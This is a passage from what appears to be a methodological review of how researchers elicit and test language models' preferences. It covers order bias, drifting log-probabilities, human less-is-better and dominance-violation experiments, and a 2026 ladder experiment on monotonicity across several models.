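If the gap d is 0.5 and the bias b is 3, the model picks x almost every time when x comes first and less than 1% of the time when it comes second. On average it picks x about 50% of the time, but without the bias it would pick x 69% of the time. Answering "A" in both orders therefore shows that the gap is smaller than the bias, but the model may still prefer one option. With $1,000 or $10,000, the gap is presumably larger than the bias, so the model chooses consistently.

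If this explanation is right, averaging would still improve the predictions, because it removes most of the bias from the data. The improvement is a good reason to ask in both orders, but it doesn't show that the model uses "A" to express indifference.

If order effects express indifference, they should largely disappear when the model can declare a tie. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models judged pairs of chatbot responses containing advertising and could choose either one or declare a tie. Most still leaned towards whichever response was labelled Version B, and only GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean in either of the study's two conditions. This is only weak evidence against the indifference explanation, because judging advertising is a different task from choosing between a car and a sum of money.

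For reversals, asking in both orders matters more than knowing which explanation is right. In the example above, suppose x is the larger amount and the researchers always list the smaller one first. The model would pick the smaller amount 99% of the time, which would look like an almost perfect direct reversal, and repeating the question in the same order would give the same result. Averaging over both orders prevents this because the average of Φ(d + b) and Φ(d − b) is above 50% whenever d is positive. The bias can therefore hide a preference for the larger amount but cannot reverse it.

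Recent measurements suggest that the size of order effects depends on both the model and the task. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the answer options in three classification tasks, and Gemma 4 31B changed its answer on 0% to 2.4% of items. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten options and describes the overall position bias as negligible, though the models still leaned slightly towards the first position. When they chose the option representing Confucian Asia, for example, it had been listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected without bias.

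The bias can even change direction within one model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, but gpt-5-mini leaned towards the last option by up to 12.9 percentage points in forced-choice questions and 23.3 points in yes/no questions. When it restated its view in its own words, it leaned towards the first option by up to 15.8 points. Researchers therefore cannot use a single measurement of a model's bias to correct its answers in every question format.

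*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the options are close in quality. This fits both explanations, and it means that a reversal between $600,000 and $800,000 is more likely to come from an order effect than a reversal between $10 and $10,000.

### Probabilities that change between identical requests

Log-probabilities eliminate sampling error, but they can vary when the same question is repeated. The critic repeatedly asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between saving a life and receiving $30. The probability it assigned to saving the life was sometimes about 40% and sometimes about 90%. The model seemed to return one of these distributions for every request over a short period, then switch to the other.

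Mazeika had not seen this problem. When he tried the same question in OpenAI's online playground, the model chose the life with a probability above 95%. He added that repeated runs of his team's experiments gave nearly identical exchange rates. The critic replied that you can't tell from the sampled letters alone whether the probability behind them has changed.

Both experiences could be accurate. Requests spread over a long period would average over the two distributions, so the results could be reproducible. The answers to twenty requests sent within a minute might all come from one distribution. The researchers would then record the model choosing the money about 12 times or about 2 times, depending on when they asked. Those twenty answers would not be independent, even at a temperature of 1.

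Later research explains how identical requests can produce different probabilities. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and batch size can affect the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab argue a model's output often varies because users don't control which batch their requests join, even though the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch. Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that the problem is not limited to graphics processors.

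Sending requests one at a time may not stop the answers from varying. Servers often store the calculations for text they have already processed and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse could change the answer at temperature 0 even when every request was sent alone. Repeated forced-choice questions are an obvious case for reuse, since their text is identical.

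These variations matter most for close choices. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts alongside different batches of other prompts, using four open models and several types of processor. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. If a model picks $10,000 over $10 with a probability of 99.9%, rounding differences are very unlikely to reverse that choice.

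Random rounding is a weaker explanation for the critic's observation of two distinct distributions, each lasting for a while. That pattern looks more like requests reaching two different server setups, or even two versions of the model. Nobody has established the cause, but Chauvin and colleagues show that a hosted model's log-probabilities can drift. Over two weeks in 2025, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages even though the prompt was always the single letter "x".

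### How to test for a direct reversal

The critic's proposed pilot, asking the model directly about a sample of obvious pairs, is a good starting point. The researchers should choose the pairs before seeing any answers. The pairs should cover several goods and include both narrow and wide gaps between the amounts.

Researchers should ask about each pair in both orders and in several wordings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* used four wordings and replaced the usual "A" and "B" with random letters. It also checked the results separately for each combination of wording and order, to make sure they did not come from pooling different conditions. With 300 pairs, two orders and five wordings, a pilot would take 3,000 requests, less than 2% of the roughly 179,000 answers in a main experiment by Mazeika and colleagues.

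Some of the questions should check for misreading. If a model picks the $10 when asked which sum it would rather receive, it should pick the $10,000 when asked which it would rather do without. A model that picks the $10 both times is probably responding to something other than the value of the money. The researchers should also ask which amount is larger, and word the question carefully, because even the word "more" can influence the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes experiments in which models' answers to maths problems shifted towards whichever of the words "more", "less" or "equal" appeared in the question.

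Where log-probabilities are available, researchers should collect them at several times and average them. Otherwise, they should sample answers at a temperature of 1 and spread the requests out over time. They should also record which version of the model responded. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns users that responses to identical requests can vary, and returns a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes.

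The researchers need to decide in advance what counts as a reversal. They could require the probability of choosing the smaller amount, averaged over the two orders, to be above 50% in all five wordings. If the model were indifferent in every pair and its lean in each wording were an independent coin flip, about 9 of the 300 pairs would still pass.

An overall accuracy score would be a poor substitute for a rule about individual pairs. To check their ladders, Ajayi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 answer 42 questions about each one, covering 21 pairs in both orders. A ladder passed if at least 95% of the answers were correct, which allows two wrong answers. Those could be two unrelated mistakes or the same pair ranked wrongly in both orders.

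Any pair that passes then needs a second round of testing with new wordings. Only the new answers should count, because the researchers picked these pairs for their unusual results, and some of those results will have been luck. If nine pairs passed by chance, each would have a 1 in 32 chance of passing again in five new wordings, so we would expect about 0.3 of them to pass. A pair that passes both rounds and the checks for misreading is unlikely to be noise, although we still wouldn't know why the model chose the smaller amount.

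The second test should follow soon after the first, because the model behind an endpoint can change. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They detected about 0.8 likely changes per endpoint per year at one provider, Chutes, and 2.2 at another, Fireworks. If a reversal disappeared after six months, the researchers might not know whether it had been noise or the model had changed. They can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on their own hardware, where they control both the model and the batches.

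## When people value less above more

Psychologists have tested the critic's assumption that inferred reversals are almost certainly noise, and in people it often fails. In several experiments, people valued the worse of two things more highly when they judged each separately, but ranked the two correctly when they compared them side by side. The errors tended to run in the same direction, which random noise does not explain.

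### Goods valued one at a time

Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale in a shop where dinnerware sets usually cost $30 to $60. One group saw a set of 24 intact pieces. Another saw a set of 40, made up of the same 24 plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. The larger set had seven more usable pieces. Students who saw only the larger set would pay $23.25 on average, while those who saw only the smaller one would pay $32.69. A third group saw both sets and priced the larger one higher, at $32.03 against $29.70.

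Hsee calls this the less-is-better effect, and he also found it with ice cream. Students who saw only one serving would pay $2.26 for seven ounces overflowing a five-ounce cup, but only $1.66 for eight ounces in a ten-ounce cup. Students who saw both offered more for the eight ounces.

Hsee argues that people who judge an option by itself rely on whatever is easy to evaluate, even if something else matters more. An attribute is hard to evaluate if they don't know what values are normal. Few people know whether eight ounces is a generous serving, but anyone can see that a cup isn't full. When people see the two servings side by side, they can easily compare the amounts of ice cream. He expects the effect to be weaker among people who know the good well, such as ice cream sellers.

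The separate prices came from different students, so no individual knowingly ranked the smaller set above the larger. Hsee therefore doesn't consider the effect a strict violation of dominance, the principle that people should prefer an option that is at least as good in every respect and better in some.

Comparisons between groups can also mislead. In an experiment reported in *Violations of Dominance in Pricing Judgments* (Mellers, Weiss and Birnbaum, 1992), one group saw mostly poor gambles and another saw mostly good ones. The first group offered $5.24 for a gamble with a 60% chance of winning $31.50 and a 40% chance of losing $9.70. The second offered $3.92 for a gamble with the same prize and a smaller loss of $5.40. Within each group, the average prices were in the right order.

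### Gambles that lose value when a prize improves

Experiments with gambles provide stronger evidence because the same person prices both options. *Utility Measurement* (Birnbaum, Coffey and colleagues, 1992) included two gambles that each had a 95% chance of paying $96 and otherwise paid either nothing or $24. The gamble with the $24 prize can never turn out worse, but when people named a fair price as a neutral judge, 60% gave it the lower price and 25% gave it the higher one.

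Mellers and colleagues found the same pattern with new participants and different amounts. They asked 58 students to price gambles that included a 95% chance of $83.50. Of these students, 54% set a higher price when the other prize was $0 than when it was $31.50, and 28% did the reverse.

The $31.50 adds only 0.05 × $31.50, or about $1.58, to the gamble's average payout. Random pricing errors could easily reverse such a small difference for any one student. But if errors were equally likely in both directions, more students should have priced the better gamble higher. Raising the stakes did not remove the reversal. With a top prize of $960, students priced the gamble with a lower prize of $0 an average of $44.20 above the one with a lower prize of $240.

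In a version with real money, 36% of people reversed the order, compared with 45% without payment, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers pointed out the reversals, only one participant defended the prices they had chosen, and most of the others said they had made a mistake. People can therefore make systematic reversals that they would not endorse.

The researchers explain these reversals with configural-weight theory. It treats a gamble's value as a weighted average of the utilities of its prizes, where each prize's weight depends on its probability, how it ranks against the other prizes, and whether it is zero. *Violations of Monotonicity in Choices between Gambles and Certain Cash* (Birnbaum and Thompson, 1996) gives approximate formulas for these weights. For someone setting a selling price, a lower prize with probability p has a weight of 0.14 + 0.74p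 if it is zero and 0.29 + 0.59p if it is positive.

At a probability of 5%, these weights are about 0.18 and 0.32. If utility is proportional to money, the values of the two $96 gambles are

with $0: 0.18 × 0 + 0.82 × 96 ≈ 79

with $24: 0.32 × 24 + 0.68 × 96 ≈ 73

Replacing $0 with $24 improves the lower prize but also increases its weight, leaving less weight for the $96. If the lower prize has a 50% probability, the gamble with $24 has the higher value, 54 to 47. This fits the data, in which the reversal appears only when the lower prize is unlikely.

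Mellers and colleagues suggest that zero may get less weight because people take 95% of $96 and ignore the zero, whereas a second positive prize prompts a longer calculation. If people used this shortcut only for gambles with two outcomes, the reversals should disappear with three. *Dominance Violations in Judged Prices of Two- and Three-outcome Gambles* (Mellers, Berretty and Birnbaum, 1995) reports that the reversals persisted.

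The reversals almost vanish when people choose between the gambles directly. Mellers and colleagues cite an experiment by Birnbaum and Sutton (1992), who showed people the two $96 gambles side by side. Only 5 of 72 chose the one with $0, although the same participants showed the usual reversal when they priced the gambles separately.

### Reversals inferred from choices

Language models in these studies make choices instead of setting prices, so the closest human parallel is an experiment in Birnbaum's (1992) *Violations of Monotonicity and Contextual Effects in Choice-Based Certainty Equivalents*. He gave 46 students a series of gambles, each with a list of cash amounts, and they circled every amount they would rather have than the gamble. He took the smallest circled amount as the gamble's value. The students never chose between two gambles, so he inferred any reversal from these values.

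The reversal appeared again with one of the lists, where students valued a 95% chance of $96 at an average of $79.20 when the other prize was $0 and $77.30 when it was $24. They had been told to prefer a gamble to any sum below its lowest prize, which should have made the reversal less likely. Half of them still reversed the order more often than they got it right, and only a quarter got it right more often.

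Within each list, the students compared both gambles with the same cash amounts. An uneven selection of comparisons therefore cannot explain this reversal, though it can make a fitted utility rank two sums in the wrong order.

Birnbaum also showed how much the amounts listed with a gamble can affect the value people give it. Each student saw every gamble twice, once with a list of mostly small amounts and once with a list of mostly large ones. The students valued a 5% chance of $48 at about $34 when the listed amounts were mostly large, and a 5% chance of $96 at about $26 when they were mostly small. A researcher with only those two results would conclude that people preferred the smaller prize.

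This effect should not carry over to language models if each question is a separate request. Birnbaum's students saw the whole list at once, whereas a model sees only two outcomes and has no memory of earlier questions. But how the model values an outcome could still depend on the other outcome in the pair.

Birnbaum and Thompson found that people sometimes value a worse gamble above a better one. They repeated the experiment with 80 students and 21 cash amounts between $1 and $99, and 47 of the students ranked the worse gamble higher in at least one of two critical pairs. In one pair, both gambles offered an 80% chance of $96, and the other prize was either $0 or $24. Students chose $70 in cash over the $0 gamble 42% of the time and over the $24 gamble 55% of the time, so they appeared to value the $0 gamble more. When the cash amounts were below $24, their choices ranked the two gambles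 correctly.

If each gamble had one average utility and the same amount of random variation, the gambles would rank in the same order at every cash amount. The Thurstonian model can fit the change in order because it lets the variances differ. It would still give the worse gamble the higher mean, since half the students gave up that gamble only when offered about $75 in cash, compared with about $64 for the better one. More data would not remove this reversal from the fitted utilities.

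Together with the direct choices, these results form a cycle. People choose the gamble with $24 over the one with $0. In Birnbaum and Thompson's experiment, 58% of choices favoured the gamble with $0 over $70, and 55% favoured $70 over the gamble with $24. The direct choices come from a separate experiment by Birnbaum and Sutton, and Birnbaum and Thompson caution that it is unclear whether any one person would make all three choices.

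Some researchers doubt that such reversals are real. In *Tests of Consequence Monotonicity in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, von Winterfeldt, Chung and colleagues (1997) compared pricing with two choice procedures and found fewer violations of monotonicity than earlier studies had. They concluded that the violations came mainly from noise in estimating certainty equivalents, the sure sums that people consider equal in value to the gambles.

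Ho, Regenwetter and colleagues (2005), in *An alternative perspective on von Winterfeldt et al.'s (1997) test*, reanalysed the main experiment by repeatedly resampling its data. They found possible violations of monotonicity in the pricing task and one of the choice procedures, but no sign of them in the other choice procedure, where von Winterfeldt and colleagues had thought violations were most pronounced.

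Noise may well explain many reversals in that experiment. It is a much weaker explanation for the pricing studies, where most people made the same error and the error recurred with new participants and amounts. An inferred reversal can therefore be a stable result of how people evaluate options, even if they would pick the better option in a direct choice.

The human experiments do not make the ranking of $10 above $10,000 much more credible. In those experiments, the better option had a feature that made it look worse, such as broken saucers, an underfilled cup, or a small prize that drew attention away from a large one. "You receive $10,000" has no such feature, though a longer description of an outcome might.

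### Choosing the worse gamble directly

People can also choose the worse option when they see both together. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, describe how to construct two gambles so that most people choose the worse one. Both are variations on a gamble with a 90% chance of paying $96 and a 10% chance of paying $12. The better gamble raises the payout to $14 for half of the $12 chance, while the worse one lowers it to $90 for a small part of the $96 chance.

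| Prize | Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $96 | 90% | 85% |
| $90 | 0% | 5% |
| $14 | 5% | 0% |
| $12 | 5% | 10% |

The better gamble is more likely to pay at least $96 (90% against 85%) and at least $14 (95% against 90%). The two gambles are equally likely to pay at least $90, and both always pay at least $12. The better gamble therefore stochastically dominates the worse one, meaning that it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more. Most participants chose the worse gamble.

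Configural-weight theory had predicted this before the experiment. In one version, a prize with probability p starts with a weight of p^0.7, so a single 10% chance has a weight of about 0.20 and two 5% chances have a combined weight of about 0.25. Splitting the low prize into $12 and $14 gives the bad outcomes more weight, and splitting the high prize into $96 and $90 does the same for the good ones. This version also shifts some weight from higher prizes to lower ones. With the parameters that Birnbaum and Navarrete quote, the better gamble has a calculated value of about 46 and the worse one about 63.

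A different display makes the right answer easy to see. Suppose both gambles are divided into the same four parts:

| Chance | Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $96 | $96 |
| 5% | $96 | $90 |
| 5% | $14 | $12 |
| 5% | $12 | $12 |

The probabilities and prizes are the same as before, but now the better gamble pays at least as much in every row. If each row counts as a separate prize, the same model correctly ranks the better gamble higher, 53 to 51.

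Birnbaum and Navarrete describe a demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman (1986) in which people chose between two gambles whose prizes depended on the colour of a marble. The display made it look as if each colour paid at least as much in the worse gamble, but the two gambles had different numbers of marbles of each colour. Of 124 people, 58% chose the worse gamble. This preference disappeared when a different display showed that each colour paid at least as much in the better gamble.

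These direct reversals depend on people failing to notice which option is better. People are unlikely to miss the difference between $10 and $10,000, so the human evidence supports the critic's expectation that direct reversals between such obvious pairs would be rare. If a model did consistently choose the $10, there would have to be another explanation. But when outcomes combine several amounts or probabilities, a consistent direct reversal could easily come from how the question presents them.

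### The uncertainty effect

Gneezy, List and Wu (2006) reported a more extreme anomaly, which they called the uncertainty effect. People valued a risky prospect below its worst possible outcome, as if they would offer less for a lottery ticket that pays either $50 or $100 than for $50.

Configural weights cannot explain this, because a weighted average of two prizes cannot fall below the value of the smaller one, however a person weights them. People may have undervalued the gamble with $24 and $96, but they still valued it at far more than $24.

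Critics objected that participants had misunderstood the instructions. Someone who thinks the ticket might pay nothing is pricing a different lottery, so a lower offer would not violate monotonicity. Defenders replied that the effect also appears among people who understand what the lottery pays, and the case remains disputed.

People who understand the prizes may still put a low price on the ticket because they dislike lotteries or distrust an unexplained random draw, not because they want less money. The ticket then differs from the sure prize in more than the amount it pays. When a language model appears to prefer less, it is likewise worth checking whether it misread the payoffs or whether some other part of the offer counted against it. Asking the model what each option pays can reveal the first problem but not the second.

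### How repeated choices separate mistakes from preferences

When experiments repeat a choice, people commonly change 15% to 30% of their answers. Researchers therefore need a way to tell how many violations are mistakes. Birnbaum (2010) uses a model of random error to judge whether a pattern of violations is systematic.

In his true-and-error model, each person has a true preference between two options but sometimes chooses the other one by mistake. Researchers present the same choice twice, with other questions in between. If true preferences stay the same during the session, anyone who switches must have made a mistake one of the two times.

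Suppose 10 out of 100 people choose the worse gamble. Perhaps those 10 prefer it and nobody makes mistakes, or perhaps nobody prefers it but everyone chooses it by mistake 10% of the time. Offering the same choice again distinguishes these possibilities. If the 10 people prefer the worse gamble, they will choose it again. If the choices are mistakes, about 18 people will switch and only one will choose the worse gamble both times.

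Real data usually contain both. Let p be the share of people who truly prefer the worse gamble and e the probability of a mistake, which is below one half. If mistakes are independent, then

P(worse gamble both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(switch) = 2e(1 − e)

Suppose 57 out of 100 people choose the worse gamble twice, 18 switch, and 25 choose the better gamble twice. The switching rate of 18% implies that e is 0.1. The first equation becomes 0.57 = 0.81p + 0.01(1 − p), so p is 0.7. About 70% of people truly prefer the worse gamble, slightly more than the 66% of answers that favoured it.

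Switching rates of 15% to 30% are common and would correspond to error rates of roughly 8% to 18%. Birnbaum and Sutton found that five people (7%) chose the worse of the two $96 gambles when comparing them directly. People probably make fewer mistakes when the better option is obvious, but mistakes could still account for all five choices.

In this model, a "true preference" is just a stable answer. A person who misreads the question the same way both times will appear to have one, and so will someone who consistently chooses the worse gamble in Birnbaum and Navarrete's recipe, even if a clearer display would immediately change their mind.

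The model can be adapted to language models by replacing people with pairs of amounts, so that p is the proportion of pairs in which the language model consistently prefers the smaller amount. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes a mistake look like a preference. This problem doesn't arise when a language model receives each question in a new conversation, because it has no access to its earlier answers.

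But an identical prompt can cause the same misreading every time. In the earlier example, a model picks $10 over $10,000 with a probability of 95% in one wording and 2% in another. Researchers who ask twice in the first wording will get $10 both times in about 90% of cases, but if they use each wording once, the answers will conflict about 93% of the time.

Repeating the question is therefore useful when the wording changes, although the true-and-error equations may no longer apply. Random mistakes at a single rate e produce switches at a rate of 2e(1 − e), which is never more than 50%. They should also produce equal numbers of switches in each direction. If nearly all the switches go from $10 in one wording to $10,000 in the other, they come from the wording rather than from random mistakes.

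## Experiments that vary the amount of a good

In several of the human experiments, people valued the worse option more highly when they judged the options separately, but chose the better one when they saw both. To look for this pattern in language models, researchers have to measure direct and inferred reversals on the same outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues did so in June 2026 with their seven-version ladders.

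### How the ladder experiment works

The middle version of each ladder is an outcome from *Utility Engineering*. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote three worse versions and three better ones. If the outcome is something bad, such as a debt, the better versions are milder. The researchers started with 146 ladders and kept 100 after a series of checks. They tested ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning.

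To look for direct reversals, they asked each model the same 42 questions per ladder that GPT-5.5 had answered when they checked the ladders. The questions cover every pair of versions in both orders, and an answer counts as wrong if the model picks the worse version.

To look for inferred reversals, they compared all seven versions with the same 30 outside statements, asking each question 20 times, ten in each order. For each ladder and outside statement, a seven-point curve shows how often the model chose each version over that statement. If the model consistently values better versions more, the curve should never fall as the versions improve. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 curves. The strict monotonicity score is the percentage that never fall.

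In the *Utility Engineering* data, $10 and $10,000 may be compared with different options, which can distort their fitted utilities and produce an apparent reversal. This design compares every amount with the same options, so a fall in the curve must have some other cause.

### The argument from A+

Ajayi and colleagues base the argument behind the experiment on work by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Let A be an outcome on a ladder, A+ a better version of it, and B an outside statement. If a model prefers A+ to A and A to B, transitivity requires it to prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+ instead, its preferences form a cycle.

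A preference for less over more normally conflicts only with the observer's assumption that more is better. In this argument, it conflicts with the model's own choice of A+ over A when the two are offered together. The argument needs these direct questions because, without them, a fall in the curve could mean that the model prefers A to A+.

Mazeika and colleagues found very few cycles in the largest models, but they tested random triples of outcomes. Three random outcomes usually have quite different utilities, which makes cycles unlikely. A and A+ are close in utility by design, so the ladders test transitivity where it is most likely to fail.

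Not every fall in a curve is a cycle, however. If the model chooses A over B 95% of the time and A+ over B 85% of the time, the curve falls, but the model still prefers both to B. Even a model with a perfectly good utility function can produce such a fall if the variances differ. Take a Thurstonian model with these values:

| Outcome | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
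| B | 0 | 0.6 |

The model would choose A+ over A 53% of the time, A over B 94% of the time, and A+ over B 75% of the time. Replacing A with A+ therefore lowers the rate of choosing it over B by 19 percentage points, even though the means are in the right order and the preferences don't form a cycle.

The argument also assumes that the model really prefers A to B. Someone torn between two very different jobs will usually still be torn if the first offers $10 more. They might pick the first job on Monday and the second on Tuesday, after the raise, without preferring less money. Forced-choice questions don't offer "no preference" as an answer, so some apparent cycles could come from arbitrary picks.

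### Results for each model

The table gives the results for all 16 configurations. Its last column shows how many curves had a statistically significant upward trend, which matters for interpreting the strict monotonicity scores.

| Model | Reasoning | Direct answers correct | Ladders with all 42 answers correct | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
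| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 95.8% | 24 | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 98.5% | 64 | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 98.4% | 56 | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 99.2% | 79 | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 99.0% | 70 | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 99.4% | 85 | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 98.8% | 74 | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 98.2% | 72 | 80.1% | 58.0% |
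| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | off | 98.6% | 63 | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | on | 97.5% | 49 | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | off | 97.7% | 47 | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | on | 94.2% | 20 | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Mistral Small | on | 98.9% | 68 | 59.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | off | 95.9% | 34 | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| Ministral 3B | off | 90.8% | 12 | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | off | not measured | not measured | 10.1% | 87.4% |

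Models rarely picked the worse version when they saw both. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so in about 25 of its 4,200 answers, and some of these may be order effects. The share of pairs in which a model picks the worse version in both orders cannot exceed its share of wrong answers, so it is at most about 0.6% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning and 9.2% for Ministral 3B.

Inferred reversals look far more common, because on average only 59.5% of curves never fall. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models contradict their own direct choices when they compare the same outcomes with something else.

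But the two scores are not on the same scale. Direct accuracy counts each correct answer, while a single fall makes a whole curve fail. Scored all-or-nothing, the 15 configurations with direct results got all 42 direct answers right on an average of 54.5 out of 100 ladders. Their average strict monotonicity score is 62.8%. By this comparison, the direct choices are no more orderly than the curves. The comparison slightly disadvantages the direct choices, since one wrong answer in 42 fails a ladder, while a curve can contain ties and still pass.

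Comparing the error rates for single steps is fairer. A curve has six steps from one version to the next. If each step has the same independent chance q of a fall, the chance that the curve never falls is (1 − q)⁶. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, a score of 41.3% implies that q is about 14%. Its direct error rate is 1.0%, but that includes easy pairs such as the worst version against the best. Of the 42 direct questions, 12 compare neighbouring versions, so even if every error were on those questions, their error rate would be only 3.5%. GPT-5.4 therefore has many more inferred reversals than its direct choices can explain.

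The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning gives a fall at 3.6% of steps and a direct error rate among neighbours of up to 6.3%, so there is no clear sign that inferred reversals are more common than direct ones for this model.

### How often a flat curve fails

Strict monotonicity is a demanding test when the curve is close to flat. If a model valued all seven versions equally and the seven measured win rates differed only by chance, they could come in any of 7! = 5,040 orders, and only one of these never falls. Ties make it easier to pass. The chance depends on how the model answers:

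| How the model answers for all seven versions | Chance that the curve never falls |
|---|---|
| Each of the 20 answers is an independent coin flip | 0.2% |
| Each of the 20 answers independently favours the ladder outcome with 99% probability | 31% |
| A coin flip settles the answer for each order, and the model repeats it ten times | 3% |
| The model always chooses the same outcome | 100% |
| The model always answers "A" | 100% |

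A slip rate of 1% would make more than two-thirds of flat curves fail. If the answers had been drawn independently at a temperature of 1, scores around 60% would not be surprising.

The trials ran at temperature 0, however, so the software always took the most probable answer and random slips were rare. At this setting, a small difference in probability can produce a large failure. Suppose that GPT-5.4 would choose one version over a statement with 51% probability and the next version with 49%. At temperature 1, we would expect the win rate to fall by two points. At temperature 0, it would fall from 100% to zero if the order of the options made no difference. A tiny change in the outcome's wording could cause such a drop.

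Temperature 0 also hides some large drops in probability. If the probability falls from 95% to 70%, the model still gives the same answer every time, and the curve stays flat. The score is therefore most sensitive to comparisons close to a tie, where a reversal is the weakest evidence about the model's values.

A model can score well because many of its comparisons are one-sided. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest score, but only 58.0% of its curves rise significantly. Since 80.1% never fall, at least 22.1% pass without a significant rise. Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. If Opus always prefers a cure for a disease to any version of a household appliance, that curve passes without testing how Opus ranks the versions.

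The supplement to the ladder experiment defines measures that could distinguish small dips from serious ones, but its tables don't include the results. One measure resamples the answers to estimate how often a curve would be monotonic. Another counts pairs of neighbouring versions whose win rates are in the wrong order and whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Even these measures would overstate how certain the dips are, because they would treat twenty near-identical answers at temperature 0 as independent.

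### Trends and held-out predictions

Ajayi and colleagues anticipated the objection that strict monotonicity is brittle, and used two measures of the overall trend. The first uses isotonic regression to fit the closest curve that never falls, then calculates R², the share of the variation in the win rates that this curve explains. In their example, the win rates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90. These fail the strict test because they fall from 0.50 to 0.48, but the fitted curve only has to replace both values with 0.49, and R² is above 0.999.

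The average R² over all configurations is 0.932. If every curve that never falls has an R² of 1, as a perfect fit should, those that fail must average about 0.83. A curve that runs 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 1 has an R² of 0.90. Failures are therefore typically larger than a fall from 0.50 to 0.48, but there is still a strong trend, since sets of seven normally distributed random values would have an average R² of 0.53 at most. The reported R² is the better of a rising fit and a falling fit, so it doesn't show that the trend goes in the right direction.

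The Jonckheere–Terpstra test does check the direction, using the individual answers to test whether the model chooses the ladder outcome more often as the versions improve. The result was significant in 77.2% of curves on average. This test also treats repeated answers as independent. If a model never chooses the first six versions and chooses the best one in only one of the two orders, the test counts ten choices out of 140, all for the best version. That looks like overwhelming evidence, but the model has effectively given one favourable answer out of 14, and a single favourable answer would fall on the best version by chance one time in seven.

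A more convincing check uses predictions. For each ladder, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the pairs of ladder versions and outside statements:

P(model chooses version t over statement c) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γc)

Here σ is the logistic function, t is the version number from 1 to 7, and γc accounts for differences in how hard the outside statements are to beat. If β is positive, a better version is more likely to win. The researchers then predicted the model's choices in the remaining 20% of pairs.

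They measured the predictions by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trial in which the model picked the ladder outcome has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen trial in which it did not. The average AUC was 0.918, compared with 0.664 when they shuffled the version numbers 200 times and refitted the regression each time. On average across model configurations, the real order predicted choices significantly better than the shuffled order on 95.1% of the ladders, after correction for multiple tests.

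This rules out the idea that the models ignore the differences between versions, but there could still be local reversals, because the regression uses a single slope for all seven versions and can predict well even if two neighbours are in the wrong order. Both noisy near ties and real preferences for particular versions would produce this combination of a strong trend and many small falls.

The score for GLM-4.5 Base, a model trained only to predict text, shows how much the scoring method matters. At 10.1% it is by far the lowest, but the researchers used this model's log-probabilities instead of sampled answers. Log-probabilities almost never tie, so even a negligible fall makes a curve fail, whereas the other models' repeated answers at temperature 0 produce many exact ties. The supplement attributes the low score to a strong trend in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with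 a significant upward trend in 87.4% of the model's curves.

### Whether the ladders are really in order

A fall in the curve counts against the model only if the higher version is actually better. Ajayi and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check this on 146 ladders. It got at least 95% of the direct choices right on 123 ladders, and it put all seven versions in exactly the intended order on 109 when it saw them together. On a further check of the individual steps, 124 ladders passed. The final 100 ladders passed all three checks.

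The researchers dropped 23 ladders because GPT-5.5 chose the worse version too often. This was a sensible way to remove ambiguous ladders, but it makes other models' low rate of direct reversals on the remaining ladders less informative, since the rate might be higher for outcomes that nobody had screened. The selection may also favour other GPT models, which are likely to share some of GPT-5.5's judgements. Similarly, Opus 4.6 may have had an advantage on ladders that it wrote itself.

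The check of individual steps was lenient. Only 9 of the 146 ladders had six steps that passed as clean improvements. Another 115 had inconclusive results, and the researchers kept them for lack of strong evidence against them. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore contain a step that did not meet the standard for a clean improvement. The researchers acknowledge that the models may be unable to tell some neighbouring versions apart, in which case a fall would reflect the ladder rather than the model's values.

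Without reasoning, the average score was 68% for ladders about life and species, 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that ordinary noise would be spread evenly across subjects, and that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data. But only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion remained after the checks, so one badly written ladder could explain much of the difference. What counts as "better" is also more debatable in religion than in matters of life and death, so the religion ladder may be less reliable.

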